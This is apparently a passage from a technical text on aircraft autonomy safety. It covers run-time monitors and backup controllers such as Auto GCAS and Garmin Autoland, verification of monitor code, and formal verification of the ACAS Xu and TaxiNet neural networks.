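The trigger must therefore be at 11,632 feet or more. The table shows what happens at other trigger distances, assuming the aircraft keep closing at full speed throughout the manoeuvre.

| Trigger distance | Distance left after 22 seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 feet | None | Possible collision about 2 seconds before the manoeuvre is complete |
| 11,300 feet | 168 feet | No collision, but too close |
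| 11,632 feet | 500 feet | Just enough |
| 20,000 feet | 8,868 feet | Safe, but the takeover comes 16.5 seconds earlier than necessary |

Assuming full closing speed during the turn is cautious, because the aircraft starts to move out of the way before the turn is complete. The other values may not be cautious. Each extra second of delay adds 506 feet to the trigger distance, and a closing speed of 600 feet per second would raise that distance to 13,700 feet. Engineers should use the worst credible values, but each allowance makes the backup controller take over earlier.

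An early takeover may be unnecessary, because in 16.5 seconds the other aircraft might turn away or the agent might deal with it properly. An unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the flight and could turn the aircraft towards something else. Pilots who experience many nuisance takeovers may also switch the system off.

A trigger based only on distance can also make the backup take over unnecessarily. In this example, VEC123's placeholder sensor gives its alert at 20,000 feet, so the agent would have 16.5 seconds to act before the backup did. Even if the agent turned at once, the aircraft could still come within 11,632 feet of each other while passing safely, and that would trigger the backup.

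A better monitor predicts where the aircraft will go. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes two ways to do this. An *explicit* monitor uses a set of safe states that engineers calculated before the flight. An *implicit* monitor calculates the backup's path during the flight, for a limited time ahead. In the implicit design, the primary controller may keep control only if:

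for every state the aircraft could reach before the next check, the backup's path from that state is safe

If this is true at the start and the monitor enforces it at every check, the backup can always fly the aircraft to safety, whatever the primary controller does. This argument is a proof that doesn't depend on how the primary controller is programmed, but it does require an accurate prediction of the aircraft's motion. The predicted path must also end somewhere safe, because a pull-up that clears one ridge could lead into the next.

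### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* classifies it as an implicit Simplex design in which the human pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft and along its projected path. Air Force Reserve Command says the system takes over when the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

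The manoeuvre is always the same, so the system only has to decide when to start it. It waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. According to Defence Blog, it also takes account of a lack of pilot input.

The F-16 already had six warnings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. A pilot who blacks out under high acceleration is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). An aircraft descending at 9,400 feet per minute would lose about 4,200 feet in those 27 seconds.

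AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Aviationist gives a 2022 count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One early rescue ended just over 500 feet above the ground.

These counts include some cases in which the software never took control. EurAsian Times describes an F-22 descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about three and a half seconds from the 1,000-foot floor. The pilot recovered the aircraft himself at 1,430 feet. The Air Force counted this as a save because he was disoriented and would probably have gone below the floor. That judgement is reasonable, but the case is evidence for the warning rather than the automatic pull-up.

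A crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how a backup can fail together with the equipment it supports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), an F-16 had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Within another 30 seconds, the fault had disabled the inertial navigation system, part of the pilot's main horizon display, and Auto GCAS, which automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground. The backup horizon display was also wrong. The pilot was in thick cloud and could not tell which way was up, a situation in which he needed Auto GCAS. He ejected at 710 feet.

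The US Navy is now adopting the technology. Its aviators had asked for it for years, and Aviation Week reports that those requests increased after an EA-18G Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew members. In September 2026, the magazine reported that installation would begin on Super Hornets and Growlers.

The Marine Corps chose a related system for its older Hornets. It engages only after the pilot has missed every warning and has no time left to respond. Of the 64 test flights, 16 were used to check for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries over desert and mountains. According to The Aviationist, the later full-performance flights produced only minor anomalies. Because these aircraft have manual throttles, the system can move the flight controls but cannot add power.

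### Garmin Autoland

Autoland takes over from a pilot who can no longer fly, and lands the aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways to activate it:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If nobody does, it activates.
- An emergency descent mode takes the aircraft down to breathable air, then checks for a response. If there is none, Autoland activates.

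The descent mode starts when cabin pressure is lost, or when the pilot has not touched the controls for some time and does not answer the question "Are you alert?" on the displays. A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot button or the disconnect button on the controls, according to *Hands off*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). A message then explains how to reactivate Autoland, in case a passenger pressed the button by mistake.

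Autoland has to decide much more than Auto GCAS. It chooses a runway based on the runway's length, width and surface, the remaining fuel, and the crosswind, terrain, obstacles and weather. It considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach, prefers those with a control tower, and changes its destination if the weather changes. If a Cirrus Vision Jet has no suitable runway within reach, the displays show passengers an instruction to use the aircraft's parachute.

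It also leaves out much of what a pilot must do. According to the FAA overview, Autoland does not see or avoid other traffic, change its route on a controller's instructions, or check notices of closed runways, and it may land against the flow of traffic. It broadcasts a distress call and waits 25 seconds before manoeuvring, so that controllers can move other aircraft. If it loses GPS, it flies straight on until the signal returns. These limits are acceptable when the alternative is an aircraft that nobody can fly, but they would be harder to accept in the routine backup for an uncrewed aircraft. An agent with the same limits would fail several of the checks that Webster and colleagues ran on VEC123.

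Autoland was on more than 2,500 aircraft by October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, the King Air landing in Colorado in December 2025. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that US and European regulators have since approved it for another turboprop. One successful landing is weak statistical evidence, since even a system that worked only 5% of the time could succeed on its first use. The case for Autoland rests mainly on certification and testing. Garmin had made about 800 automatic landings before the first aircraft was approved.

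The Colorado landing was also an unusual first case, because neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a statement from the operator explaining why the crew left Autoland in control. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why cabin pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the emergency system, which was "binary (all-or-nothing)". They monitored Autoland and were ready to take over.

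Meanwhile, Autoland was flying the aircraft correctly but falsely broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" to everyone on the frequency. The FAA overview describes a check for pilot response before activation after an emergency descent. The operator says that the systems engaged automatically, but doesn't say whether the crew saw such a check or left it unanswered. Either way, the system reported that the pilots could not fly because the conditions for activation had been met. A better design would record "pressure lost" and "pilot unresponsive" separately and broadcast only what it had established.

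The records of Auto GCAS and Autoland support the idea of an automatic takeover. But neither system is a BDI agent, so their records are not evidence about agents with beliefs, goals and plans.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A verified agent needs monitoring for a different reason. Its proof has the form

assumptions ⇒ □safe

If one of the proof's assumptions stops being true during the flight, the proof no longer applies, even though the agent's program hasn't changed. The aircraft may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

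*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed an architecture that lets the agent assess whether it is still within the conditions under which the regulator approved it. A *safety model* contains the limits and assumptions from the aircraft's certification, and a *self model* describes its components and how each should behave. The agent compares both models with what is happening. Despite the paper's title, the agent cannot approve itself for new conditions.

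In their example, a sensor should provide 20 updates a second according to the self model. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has a fault. It might then tell the operator, change the mission, or ignore that sensor and rely on others. Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that sends wrong data at the correct rate is harder to detect. To do so, the agent would need a description of plausible data.

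VEC123 had no such monitors, but its checks suggest what they could measure.

| Assumption | Measurement in flight | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's range is between 5,096 and 6,096 metres, the values that AJPF checked | The distance at which it first reports aircraft that broadcast their position | Leave busy airspace |
| The aircraft turns at 0.83° per second | The actual rate in each turn | Begin avoidance earlier |
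| Every subsystem replies when polled | The time since its last reply | Treat the subsystem as failed |
| The Planner's route avoids the intruder | The predicted distance along the route | Request another route, or switch to the backup |

The warning reaches the agent as a new belief, such as `sensorDegraded`. A Gwendolen agent would ignore it without a matching plan, so engineers should add these warnings to the environment model and check the response before flight:

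□(B sensorDegraded ⇒ ◇A leaveBusyAirspace)

The monitor must activate the backup controller directly if the agent's computer has failed or a collision is seconds away. For slower problems, it is better to warn the agent, which can weigh the fault against the rest of the mission.

Many of the formulas from the model checker need a deadline before a monitor can use them. A monitor can never report a violation of □(alert ⇒ ◇avoiding), because the agent might still comply later. It can report a violation of □(alert ⇒ ◇≤5 avoiding) if five seconds pass after an alert without the agent avoiding. Some assumptions, such as the assumption that the engineers thought of every hazard, cannot be monitored at all because no instrument can measure whether they hold.

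### Verifying the monitor

A faulty monitor could miss a real danger or take control from an agent that was flying correctly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, a paper by researchers at Galois, NASA and elsewhere, divides this problem into validation and verification. Validation means checking whether the monitor enforces the property that people intended, and verification means checking whether the code on the aircraft does what the monitor's specification requires.

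The paper is mainly about verifying monitors written in Copilot, a NASA language. An engineer describes streams of values and the conditions that should trigger a response, and Copilot generates a C program. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. The specification takes a few lines, but the C program has to store the five readings in a fixed block of memory, keep track of which is the oldest and overwrite it with each new reading. Each of these steps could contain a mistake.

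A tool called CopilotVerifier compares the two versions. It translates both into logical formulas and uses automatic solvers to prove that they stay in step, a relationship called *bisimulation*:

1. The two versions start in matching states.
2. If their states match and they receive the same input, they trigger the same responses with the same values.
3. Their next states also match.

By induction, they behave identically for input sequences of any length. The tool also proves either that the C program cannot crash or that it crashes only where the specification does. It repeats the proof for each monitor, which is far easier than proving that Copilot's compiler is correct for every possible monitor. The team built the tool in just under a year.

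CopilotVerifier found bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and incorrect C code. In one case, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for an input of zero in the C program, instead of the 0 given by the specification. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed would have classified level flight as a climb. The developers have fixed all the bugs the paper reports.

The proof covers only the monitor's logic. The rest of the aircraft's software has to supply the readings, run the monitor on time and carry out the response. In the thermostat example, the generated code calls a function named `heaton`, which another programmer has to write. If that function does nothing, the room stays cold even though the monitor is correct. The proof also doesn't show that 18 °C is the right temperature. Likewise, a collision monitor could be proved correct with its trigger wrongly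 set at 10,000 feet instead of 11,632.

### A proof before flight and a monitor during it

Verification and monitoring each cover cases that the other misses, so an agent that has one still benefits from the other.

| | Proof about the agent | Run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every execution allowed by the environment model | The present flight |
| What it examines | The agent's program and beliefs | The aircraft, as its sensors measure it |
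| Unforeseen events | No guarantee if the model leaves them out | Protection if the event crosses the boundary in time |
| Main weaknesses | False assumptions, weak formulas | Bad sensor data, a late trigger, a failed backup |
| When it finds a problem | Engineers repair the program on the ground | The backup has to succeed immediately |

The monitor's main advantage is that it observes the real aircraft. Its drawback is that it detects a fault in the agent only when the aircraft is already close to danger. In 2011, Webster and colleagues planted an error that made the agent turn back towards an approaching object. If a checker found this error, the software could be repaired, but by the time a monitor detected it, the aircraft would already be in an emergency.

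How much the backup improves safety depends on whether it and the agent can fail together. Suppose the agent leads the aircraft into danger on one flight in 10,000, and the backup fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, an accident follows on one flight in a million. If half of the dangerous situations come from a fault that also disables the backup, as the electrical failure did in South Korea, an accident follows on about one flight in 20,000, which is fifty times as often.

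A second copy of the agent would be a poor backup because it would make the same mistakes. *GURU* reports that in nuclear control systems, the main concern with identical copies is that they share software faults, and that the established defence is to use different designs. On an aircraft, the monitor should also have its own power supply and, where possible, its own sensors. If the agent and the monitor rely on the same detect-and-avoid sensor and it misses an intruder, the agent won't turn to avoid it and the monitor won't take over.

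## Proving properties of a neural network that advises on collision avoidance

Engineers can use a monitor to guard a component that nobody has verified. They can also prove properties of some neural networks before flight, as they do for an agent. This is easiest for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those researchers built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

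### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses measurements of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to advise its own aircraft which way to turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain that this table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. An early prototype has 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

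| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder, ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, θ | −180° to 180° |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, ψ | −180° to 180° |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | Nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
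| Previous advice | Five values |

Each combination of the last two inputs has its own network, which makes 9 × 5 = 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and calculates a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one is 3° per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

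Each network has 300 units in six layers. A unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets about 13,000 weights and constants per network. An engineer can read an agent plan and see what it is for, but nobody can do that with the weights and constants.

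### One property in words and in numbers

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the prototype. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As bounds on the inputs and outputs, with angles in radians, this becomes:

```
if    1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 feet
      −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06           (within 3.4° of straight ahead)
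      ψ ≥ 3.10                   (within 2.4° of the opposite heading)
      own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
      intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second
then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

The formal property is much weaker than its description in words. At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart, so if they are at the same altitude, even a strong turn would come far too late. The bound on ψ covers headings on only one side of exactly opposite. A left turn would also satisfy the property, although the Rules of the Air require a right turn. The property is a reasonable check that the network behaves consistently in one small region, but engineers would need to check many more regions to cover head-on encounters.

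### How a solver covers every input

Even this small region contains infinitely many combinations of inputs, so testing cannot cover it. A solver instead searches for a counterexample, an input within the bounds for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

The search is possible because a ReLU unit is always either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

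A network with two units shows how a solver avoids trying them all. Suppose the input x is between −1 and 2, and

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

The property to prove is y ≤ 2. A quick first attempt is to bound each unit separately. Unit a is at most 2 and unit b is at most 1, so y is at most 3. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because a and b never reach their largest values together. The solver therefore splits on unit a:

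| Case | Range of x | a | b | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is on | 0 to 2 | x | 0 | x | 2 |
| a is off | −1 to 0 | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

The largest value of y in either case is 2, so the property holds for every x in the range. Two units have four combinations of modes, but the solver had to check only two because fixing the mode of a also fixed the mode of b. If the property had been y ≤ 1.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

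Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues developed, delays splitting. It lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent for a while, then repairs the mismatch, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. The researchers found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for tighter bounds to settle the rest.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

The best general-purpose solver solved only three of eight simple test problems on these networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Checking the ten real properties took much longer.

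| Property | Networks tested | Held | Failed | Ran out of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
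| 5, 6, 9 and 10. One particular piece of advice in one region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

The hours exclude the tests that ran out of time. The rest add up to about ten days of computing.

The two failures had different causes. In the first, property 2 itself was wrong. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and so may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table for that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

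### The same networks in 2026

These networks are still a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between tools that verify neural networks. The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools.

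The 2026 competition had 186 questions about ACAS Xu, covering the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered every question. PyRAT needed less than four seconds for almost all of them, and 25 seconds for one of the hardest. The leading tools start with bounds, as in the example above, and split the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. They gain much of their speed by processing many cases at once on graphics processors.

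The property held in 139 of the 186 cases and failed in 47. Judging by the order of the published results, 39 of the failures concern property 2, which the engineers had already decided was wrong. Another six concern properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks handle aircraft that will stay vertically separated for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" can be good advice. The other two failures concern properties 7 and 8. Reluplex had run out of time on property 7, but all three tools found a counterexample to it in less than two seconds.

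Larger networks give more mixed results.

| Networks | Weights and constants in each | Questions | Share solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
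| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The difficulty of a question depends on more than the size of the network. Some of the questions about the largest network allow a change to only a single pixel, so most of its units can never switch mode. The best tool solved 63% of another set of 60 questions about image classifiers, which the set's designer selected partly because a leading tool had failed on them. A high share of solved questions therefore means little unless the size of the input region is also given.

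### Proofs that rounding can break

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its steps. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. If rounding errors hide a counterexample, the solver will give an *unsound* result, reporting that a property holds when it does not.

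Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. One of their results may be wrong. They reported that property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. In 2026, it appears to fail on 34 of the same 36, and several tools proved that it holds on the other two. Rounding or a small change in how the bounds were entered could explain the difference.

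Counterexamples close to a boundary cause disputes too. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases will still depend on the software that runs the network. The aircraft's computer may also round differently. Proving each property with a margin would be a sensible precaution, for example by showing that the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 0.001 above the lowest score.

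Rounding is only one source of error. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such errors, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A regulator would need more than an error-free competition result, for the same reason that AJPF would need tool qualification. In the long term, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

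### Matching the table and avoiding collisions

Even a sound proof of all ten properties would leave two larger claims unproven. One is that the networks match the table. The properties cover only a few regions, so a network could satisfy them all and still disagree with the table elsewhere. An exact match may not be the right goal, though. The table has entries only at its grid points, and Katz and colleagues report that the network's smoother output sometimes performs better. A perfect copy would also repeat any mistakes in the table.

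The other claim is that an aircraft following the advice never collides. To prove this, engineers must combine the networks with a model of how the aircraft moves, because each turn changes the inputs for the next piece of advice. This is called *closed-loop verification*. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempts it for the full range of speeds and directions.

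They made every assumption in the system's favour. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A collision, for their purposes, means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, for each piece of advice.
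3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on the rounded values, and keep only the cases in which the networks would have given that advice.
4. Repeat until no cases are left, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where every encounter begins.
5. If an encounter does lead to a collision, replay it with the original networks and no rounding.

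The first attempt used about 1.27 million cells and usually found a collision in less than a minute. The replay confirmed that the collision also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this.

In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder is approaching from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns the aircraft back into it. Designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of collisions in simulation, but a system can reduce that total while causing some collisions that would not have happened without it.

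Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises), after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof also applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs before the networks use them. Engineers could install that rounding on the aircraft, but the advice would be slightly worse. The system would then behave like a large table again, but would still need only enough memory to store the networks.

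Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search at finding these collisions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, most batches contained none. At the same altitude, no simulated collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

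These results show that a system could satisfy the local properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision. They concern an early prototype, so they are not evidence that a finished version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

### Compared with the proof about an agent

| | Advisory network | BDI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Every number within the bounds, for a single calculation | Every sequence of inputs that the environment model allows |
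| What it leaves out | What happens after the advice | Exact distances and speeds, unless the model includes them |
| Source of the specification | The designers' expectations for particular regions | The Rules of the Air and interviews with experts |
| What a failure provides | Input values that produce the wrong advice | The steps and beliefs that led to the violation |
| Usual repair | Retrain the network | Change a plan |

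The network's proof is stronger in one respect, because a network solver covers every value in a range, and does so in seconds, while AJPF checked the range of VEC123's sensor only in whole metres. But the solver's proof has no "always" or "eventually", so it cannot express a requirement that depends on what the agent does over a whole flight, such as deleting an old fuel reading.

The specification is usually harder to write for learned components. Rushby points out in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that they come with training data instead of explicit requirements. ACAS Xu is an exception because the designers already had a table of good advice and every input has a physical meaning. A network that processes camera images has no single input that means "intruder ahead", so even the third property would be hard to write.

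The greatest difference is in what engineers can do after a failure. Webster and colleagues repaired VEC123's fuel fault by adding one step to a plan. The counterexample to property 8 gave the exact inputs that produced the wrong advice, but the mistake was not in any single one of the network's 13,000 numbers. Retraining may correct the advice for those inputs and change it elsewhere, so engineers would have to prove every property again, which is a minor inconvenience at current speeds. The main drawback is that engineers may not learn why the fault occurred, or whether similar ones remain outside the regions they checked.

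Engineers can sometimes find a likely cause for a collision. In one that Bak and Tran found, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point the input angle jumps from −180° to 180°, although the intruder has barely moved. An engineer could correct this by representing the angle differently.

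An agent and an advisory network could also work together, with a contract for each:

- Network: intruder close ahead ⇒ turn advised
- Agent: turn advised ⇒ ◇turn commanded

Engineers could prove both and conclude that the agent eventually commands a turn when an intruder is close ahead. They would still need a closed-loop proof that the turn takes the aircraft away from danger. In the encounter where the intruder is behind, an agent that followed the advice would satisfy its contract but still turn into the intruder's path.

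## Neural networks that see or plan for the agent

An ACAS Xu network takes inputs such as distance and speed, but a camera supplies only pixels. A colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a runway. A network that plans raises a different problem, because it can produce steps that no checker examined before take-off.

### Specifying what a network should see

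A solver can still prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change a network's answer, but this doesn't show that the answer is right.

Engineers can restore meaningful inputs by adding a second network that generates the pictures fed to the first. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues included questions about a combined network of this kind for a taxiing aircraft. The network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre-line, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the picture. But the property to be proved is only that the output stays close to a simple linear approximation, so a proof would not show that the network sees correctly. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses learned models to verify camera-based control, with a taxiing aircraft as one case. Any such proof covers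 only the pictures the model can generate, so it leaves out wet tarmac if the model never generates such pictures.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a method that starts with the rest of the aircraft's system, checking that it is safe when perception is perfect. The method then calculates the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding requirement on the network's estimates that still keeps the system safe. Engineers can use this requirement to train, test or monitor the network, but they still have to find out how often the network meets it.

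### TaxiNet as a table of error rates

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network for keeping an aircraft on the centre-line of a taxiway. It takes one camera picture and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates, then analysed the whole system with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

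They had 11,108 pictures with known positions. They divided position into five bands and heading into three, and counted the network's answers for each. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

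The model then repeats a short cycle:

1. Given the true position and heading, each possible estimate occurs with its measured probability.
2. The controller uses the estimates to choose left, right or straight on.
3. The aircraft moves, which gives it a new true position and heading.
4. The run ends in an error if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35° off course.

PRISM calculates the probability of reaching an error within a set number of steps. The model contains only the tables, so the size of the network does not affect the calculation. One query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

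The first few steps are simple enough to work out by hand from the published model. When the aircraft is on the centre-line and pointing straight ahead, the network reports "on the line, heading left" with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, and the controller responds by turning right. Including the other misleading combinations, the chance of an unnecessary turn is 27% to the right and 12% to the left. The next estimate usually leads to a correction. But if the aircraft is now pointing right and the network reports that it is heading left, the controller may turn it further right, past the 35° limit. The chance of this kind of error within two steps is about 1%.

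That figure applies to a very coarse model, in which one turn moves the aircraft into the next heading band. It is not an estimate for Boeing's aircraft, but it does show which mistakes matter. Păsăreanu and colleagues remark that the network makes no "blatant" errors such as confusing the two sides of the centre-line, and their position table has only eight errors of that kind. For heading, however, the network mistook right for left 211 times, and this mistake causes nearly all of the two-step errors.

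The analysis assumes that the pictures are independent and representative, and that taxiway conditions stay the same. To allow for limited data, the researchers also used a tool that puts a confidence interval around each error rate, but it got no further than four steps in two hours. They left out mistakes that never appeared in the data, which made little difference in the one case they could calculate both ways. But zero mistakes in 2,101 pictures is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.14% (3 ÷ 2,101, at 95% confidence).

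### A guard that rejects doubtful pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that checks the network's internal activity. They used a tool and a separate set of 5,554 pictures to search for activity patterns in three of the later layers that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. One pattern occurred in 755 pictures, and the network was wrong about all of them. When a new picture produces one of the chosen patterns, the guard rejects it and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

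The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures, or 17.9%. The first two rows of the table are the researchers' measurements. The other rows follow from their model for an aircraft that starts on the line, pointing straight.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position band correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading band correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Unnecessary turn at the next step | 38.6% | 31.9% |
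| More than 35° off course within two steps | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |

Accuracy rises only slightly, but the guard is particularly good at removing the pictures that lead to serious errors. Among the pictures that pass, the network mistakes right for left 4.8% of the time instead of 10.7%.

The model also puts the probability of aborting at about three in 100 million, because 17.9% of pictures are rejected and aborting takes ten rejections in a row. This calculation assumes that each rejection is independent of the others. If low sun caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures would probably be rejected as well, and the true probability of aborting could approach 17.9%. The model also lets the camera take all ten pictures before the aircraft moves.

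### How missed detections limit a verified agent

Independence matters even more when a network has to detect other aircraft. Suppose AJPF has proved that the agent always responds to a reported intruder:

□(B intruder ⇒ ◇B avoiding)

Suppose also that the camera network fails to report 5% of intruders in time. In 1,000 encounters, the agent responds to 950 and never learns of the other 50. The formula holds in all 1,000, because it requires a response only when the agent has the belief `intruder`.

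If the agent's program had a fault that made it ignore 1% of reported intruders, the total failure rate would be

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%

Repairing and verifying the agent removes the 0.95% and leaves the 5%. No further work on its program can improve that figure.

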